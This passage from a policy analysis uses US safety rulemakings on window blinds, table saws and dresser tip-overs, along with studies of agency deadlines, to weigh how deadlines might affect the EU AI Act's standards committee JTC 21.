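The association argued in court that the CPSC should have addressed this revision when it first proposed the rule. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Pan (2023) rejected the argument because the association had not approved the text until seven months after the proposal, and the CPSC had no duty to evaluate "an unfinished draft". The court also upheld the CPSC's finding that the industry standard left too much risk, and accepted that the CPSC could aim to eliminate the danger rather than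 just reduce it.

The rule failed because of the CPSC's own mistakes. It had not published the incident reports behind its injury figures. It had estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of ready-made ones, although a custom blind can cost as much as $5,000. It also gave firms only 180 days to comply, relying on the head of one company, who thought that was plenty. At least 401 commenters had called that deadline unworkable, and the CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years, depending on the product.

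The staff had also noted that a later date would reduce safety only slightly, because old blinds stay on windows for years. So the CPSC gained little from the earlier date and gave the industry one of its winning arguments. A regulator that sets an unrealistic start date can lose more time in court than it saves.

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association says its standard has succeeded in significantly reducing incidents and that its members have always treated compliance as mandatory. It accuses the CPSC of bypassing the process Congress set. The Consumer Federation of America stresses that children kept dying while the industry fought the rule, including a two-year-old in July 2023. That child died after the rule's original start date, but the rule might not have prevented the death because it would have covered only blinds made from that date on.

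Seven revisions in 26 years could be steady improvement or concessions each just big enough to avoid a CPSC rule. The timing of the last revision suggests that the threat of a rule mattered, because the WCMA had left custom blinds out in 2018 and moved to cover them as the CPSC was preparing to act. However, both had begun work by late 2021, and the court's account doesn't show who prompted whom.

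The ruling left custom blinds under the industry standard, with no federal rule on their operating cords. To issue a new rule, the CPSC would have to show that the standard's 2022 revision, which was still a draft when the agency proposed the first rule, is also inadequate.

### Table saws: a proposal that outlasted its supporters

In 1999 inventors developed SawStop, a system that stops a table saw's blade on contact with flesh. They petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003 to require that kind of protection on all table saws. The CPSC opened a formal case in October 2011 and proposed a rule in May 2017. Under the proposed test, a probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut the probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres.

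The CPSC published a revised proposal in November 2023, announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and withdrew it on 29 September, according to the Federal Register (2025). By law, the agency should issue or withdraw a rule within 60 days of proposing it, but it may extend that period for good cause. The deadline did little to speed up the decision, which came more than eight years after the CPSC first proposed the rule.

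The Power Tool Institute, which represents saw makers, argued in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that voluntary standards were already improving safety and that the law required the CPSC to rely on them if they were adequate. It also predicted that the rule would more than double the price of a saw and might drive some manufacturers out of the market. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office that represents small businesses, found the CPSC's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient and wrote that its objections from 2017 still applied.

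The National Consumers League said table saws caused 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the League gave these figures while criticising the Federal Trade Commission, which had also recommended against the rule. At that rate, saws would have caused about 33,000 amputations between the 2017 proposal and its withdrawal. The rule could have prevented only some of them, because it would have applied only to new saws.

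For the same reason, neither side can prove much from the total number of injuries. Injuries could stay high for years after a voluntary standard took effect, either because people keep old saws or because the standard was too weak. Telling which would require injury rates for saws built to the latest standard.

Throughout the rulemaking, saw makers could cite the CPSC's duty to rely on industry standards, but the agency didn't give that duty as its reason for withdrawing the rule. If the CPSC had decided that the voluntary standard was adequate, it would have had to publish that finding. In the withdrawal notice, the CPSC made no such finding and said only that it no longer intended to issue a final rule. The CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* described the abandoned rules as ones that had sat on the agency's agenda for years.

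By then the CPSC had new leadership. *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, places the withdrawals in the context of a dispute over the removal of several commissioners. The longer a rule stays unfinished, the greater the chance that someone who dislikes it will come to power. Saw makers who opposed the rule may not have planned on any of these events, but they benefited from the years of delay.

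The industry was also divided. SawStop's inventors had the technology and asked for the rule, while other makers would have had to license, develop or buy something similar. There is still no federal limit on how deeply a table saw may cut someone who touches the blade, and the CPSC would have to start again with a new proposal to set one.

### Furniture tip-overs: a standard approved in 34 days

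Chests of drawers can fall on children who climb them. In November 2022 the CPSC issued its own stability rule, due to take effect on 24 May 2023. That December, Congress passed the STURDY Act (Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth), which gave industry a chance to replace that rule.

Congress set the main requirements itself. The tests had to simulate the weight of children up to 60 pounds and account for carpets, full drawers, several open drawers and the force of a child pulling or climbing. If a recognised standards body published a standard meeting these requirements within 60 days, the CPSC would have to adopt it in place of its own rule. Otherwise, the CPSC had a year from the date of the Act to write a new rule.

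President Biden signed the law on 29 December 2022. ASTM International, a private standards body, approved a revised standard 34 days later, on 1 February 2023. The CPSC voted 3–1 in April to adopt it and set 1 September as the start date.

The committee must have drawn on earlier work to write the standard in those 34 days. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) describes how the agency worked for more than five years with manufacturers, retailers, consumer groups and safety experts, partly inside the ASTM process. They continued to work together during the drafting and voting and after the Act passed, including at meetings at the CPSC's laboratory in January 2023.

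The tests in ASTM's standard and the CPSC's November rule also simulate a carpet in the same way and fill drawers to 8.5 pounds per cubic foot. No published account shows how many clauses ASTM had settled before the Act, but the committee had probably done most of the technical work by then. The Act is therefore good evidence that a deadline can get a committee to finish, but weak evidence of how fast a committee can solve a new problem.

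Furniture makers had a strong reason to finish their standard within the 60 days. If they had missed the deadline, the CPSC's November rule would still have been due to bind them in May, leaving them with the regulator's version. Under a plain readiness trigger, a late standard would instead have postponed their duties.

Firms may also have preferred the content of the ASTM text. Richard Trumka Jr., the only commissioner who voted against it, called its adoption a "grave error" that would increase children's risk of death. Woodworking Network reported that he proposed three motions and eight amendments, all of which failed. Firms could therefore have hurried to get a milder rule, the same motive that a fixed date can create in Europe.

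But several groups with no reason to want a weak rule supported the standard. Parents Against Tip-Overs wrote to the CPSC jointly with the furniture industry to ask for it, and Consumer Reports and Kids in Danger also asked for it. Congress had also limited how weak the standard could be by listing what it had to test. The AI Act's requirements are much broader, so a committee rushing to meet a deadline under that law would have more room to finish early by requiring less.

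### Hammer provisions: a strict rule if the agency is late

A deadline doesn't help much if nothing happens when an agency misses it, so Congress sometimes adds a hammer provision, which automatically imposes a set consequence. *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service review of ways to speed up agencies, gives the hazardous waste amendments of 1984 as an example.

Under those amendments, bans on disposing of certain hazardous wastes on land would take effect unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted by set deadlines. The EPA had 32 months to decide whether the ban on one group of wastes was unnecessary to protect health and the environment, and 45 months to issue rules for disposal in deep injection wells.

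Under an ordinary deadline, a chemical plant that sends waste to a landfill gains from every month the EPA is late, because it can keep using the landfill on the old terms. Under the 1984 law, the plant would lose the landfill altogether if the EPA was late, so firms that would normally fight a new rule have a reason to help the agency finish one.

The EPA largely kept to the dates. It issued its rules for the main groups of waste between 1986 and 1990, each within about a month of its deadline. But for some of the wastes due in 1988 and 1989 it set no treatment standard, and a milder restriction applied until the last deadline in May 1990. Still, this record was better than the agency's record under the Clean Air Act, where it missed 256 of its 338 deadlines, according to an audit cited by the Congressional Research Service. The two sets of tasks differed in difficulty, so the hammer can't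 explain the whole gap.

Congress set a milder consequence for missing a deadline in a 1990 law on food labels. If the Food and Drug Administration had not issued final rules within 24 months, its own proposed rules would have become binding. The agency often missed deadlines but substantially met this one.

According to a case study of that law, the hammer also had drawbacks: officials neglected other duties, passed decisions down to more junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. A text finished under a hammer may therefore be of poor quality.

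### How much do ordinary deadlines speed up an agency?

The main study of ordinary deadlines, *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), compared federal rulemakings with and without deadlines from the late 1980s to 2003. Only about 8% of the rulemakings had a deadline set by statute.

A rulemaking took 511 days on average, and a deadline shortened it by around 100 days, or roughly a fifth. Agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases, but a missed deadline can still speed up a rulemaking. For example, an agency that takes 14 months to finish a rule due in 12 might have taken 17 without a deadline.

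Gersen and O'Connell call the effects modest. The estimate is also uncertain because, they found, Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules. Agencies might hurry such rules anyway, in which case the 100-day estimate overstates the deadline's effect. Important rules may also be more complicated and more disputed, in which case the estimate understates it.

Deadlines save time partly because agencies do less before a rule takes effect. Rules with deadlines were more likely to be issued as "interim final rules", which an agency can put into force before it has considered public comments. JTC 21's fast track similarly saves time by leaving comments for the next version of a standard. Deadlines also draw staff away from work without deadlines, so speeding up one rule can delay another.

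The R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* found that agencies met fewer than half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, but nearly 80% of those set by courts. This is probably partly because judges can follow up on a missed deadline. Judges also tend to set deadlines after an agency has already worked on a rule for years, so less work remains.

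Deadlines may matter more for whether a rule appears than for when. *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, a study of rules proposed over ten years, found that agencies were more likely to finish rules with a statutory deadline but were less accurate in forecasting when they would finish them. The less accurate forecasts would make it harder for firms to plan their compliance work.

### From American agencies to a European committee

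These figures describe public agencies, whose staff work for the government and whose delays can be challenged in court. Much of JTC 21's drafting depends on people whose employers can give them other work at any time. A deadline that speeds up an agency by 100 days might speed up JTC 21 much less. The committee missed two deadlines in 2025, which doesn't suggest that deadlines have a strong effect on it.

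The saw and blind makers also had more to gain than most firms under the AI Act, because they were fighting over whether a rule would exist. Table-saw makers have avoided the proposed duty unless the CPSC starts a new rulemaking. The AI Act's duties are already law, and a firm that delayed a standard under the Commission's 2025 clause would at best have gained some months and a few exempt products. Neither case provides clear proof that American firms stalled, and even such proof would not show that European firms would stall for a smaller gain.

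A finished alternative would still put pressure on an AI standards committee, as it did on ASTM in the furniture case. The CPSC had published its own rule before ASTM's 60 days began, so ASTM had little reason to doubt that it would act. The European Commission, by contrast, had no plans for common specifications on AI in February 2026, so a committee had little reason to fear that they would replace its standards.

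EU lawmakers could fill that gap without a second team of experts by adapting the food-label law's approach. If a standard is not ready by a set date, firms that follow the latest draft to have passed public enquiry would get a temporary presumption of conformity. An objector could then no longer keep everyone waiting, and small firms would have a draft to follow.

But such a rule would help whoever liked the current draft. If firms had weakened the draft, they would only have to wait for the date, and a consumer group with a sound objection would lose its bargaining power. The European Commission would need to check the draft before it took effect and be willing to refuse it, but a refusal would leave firms without a standard again.
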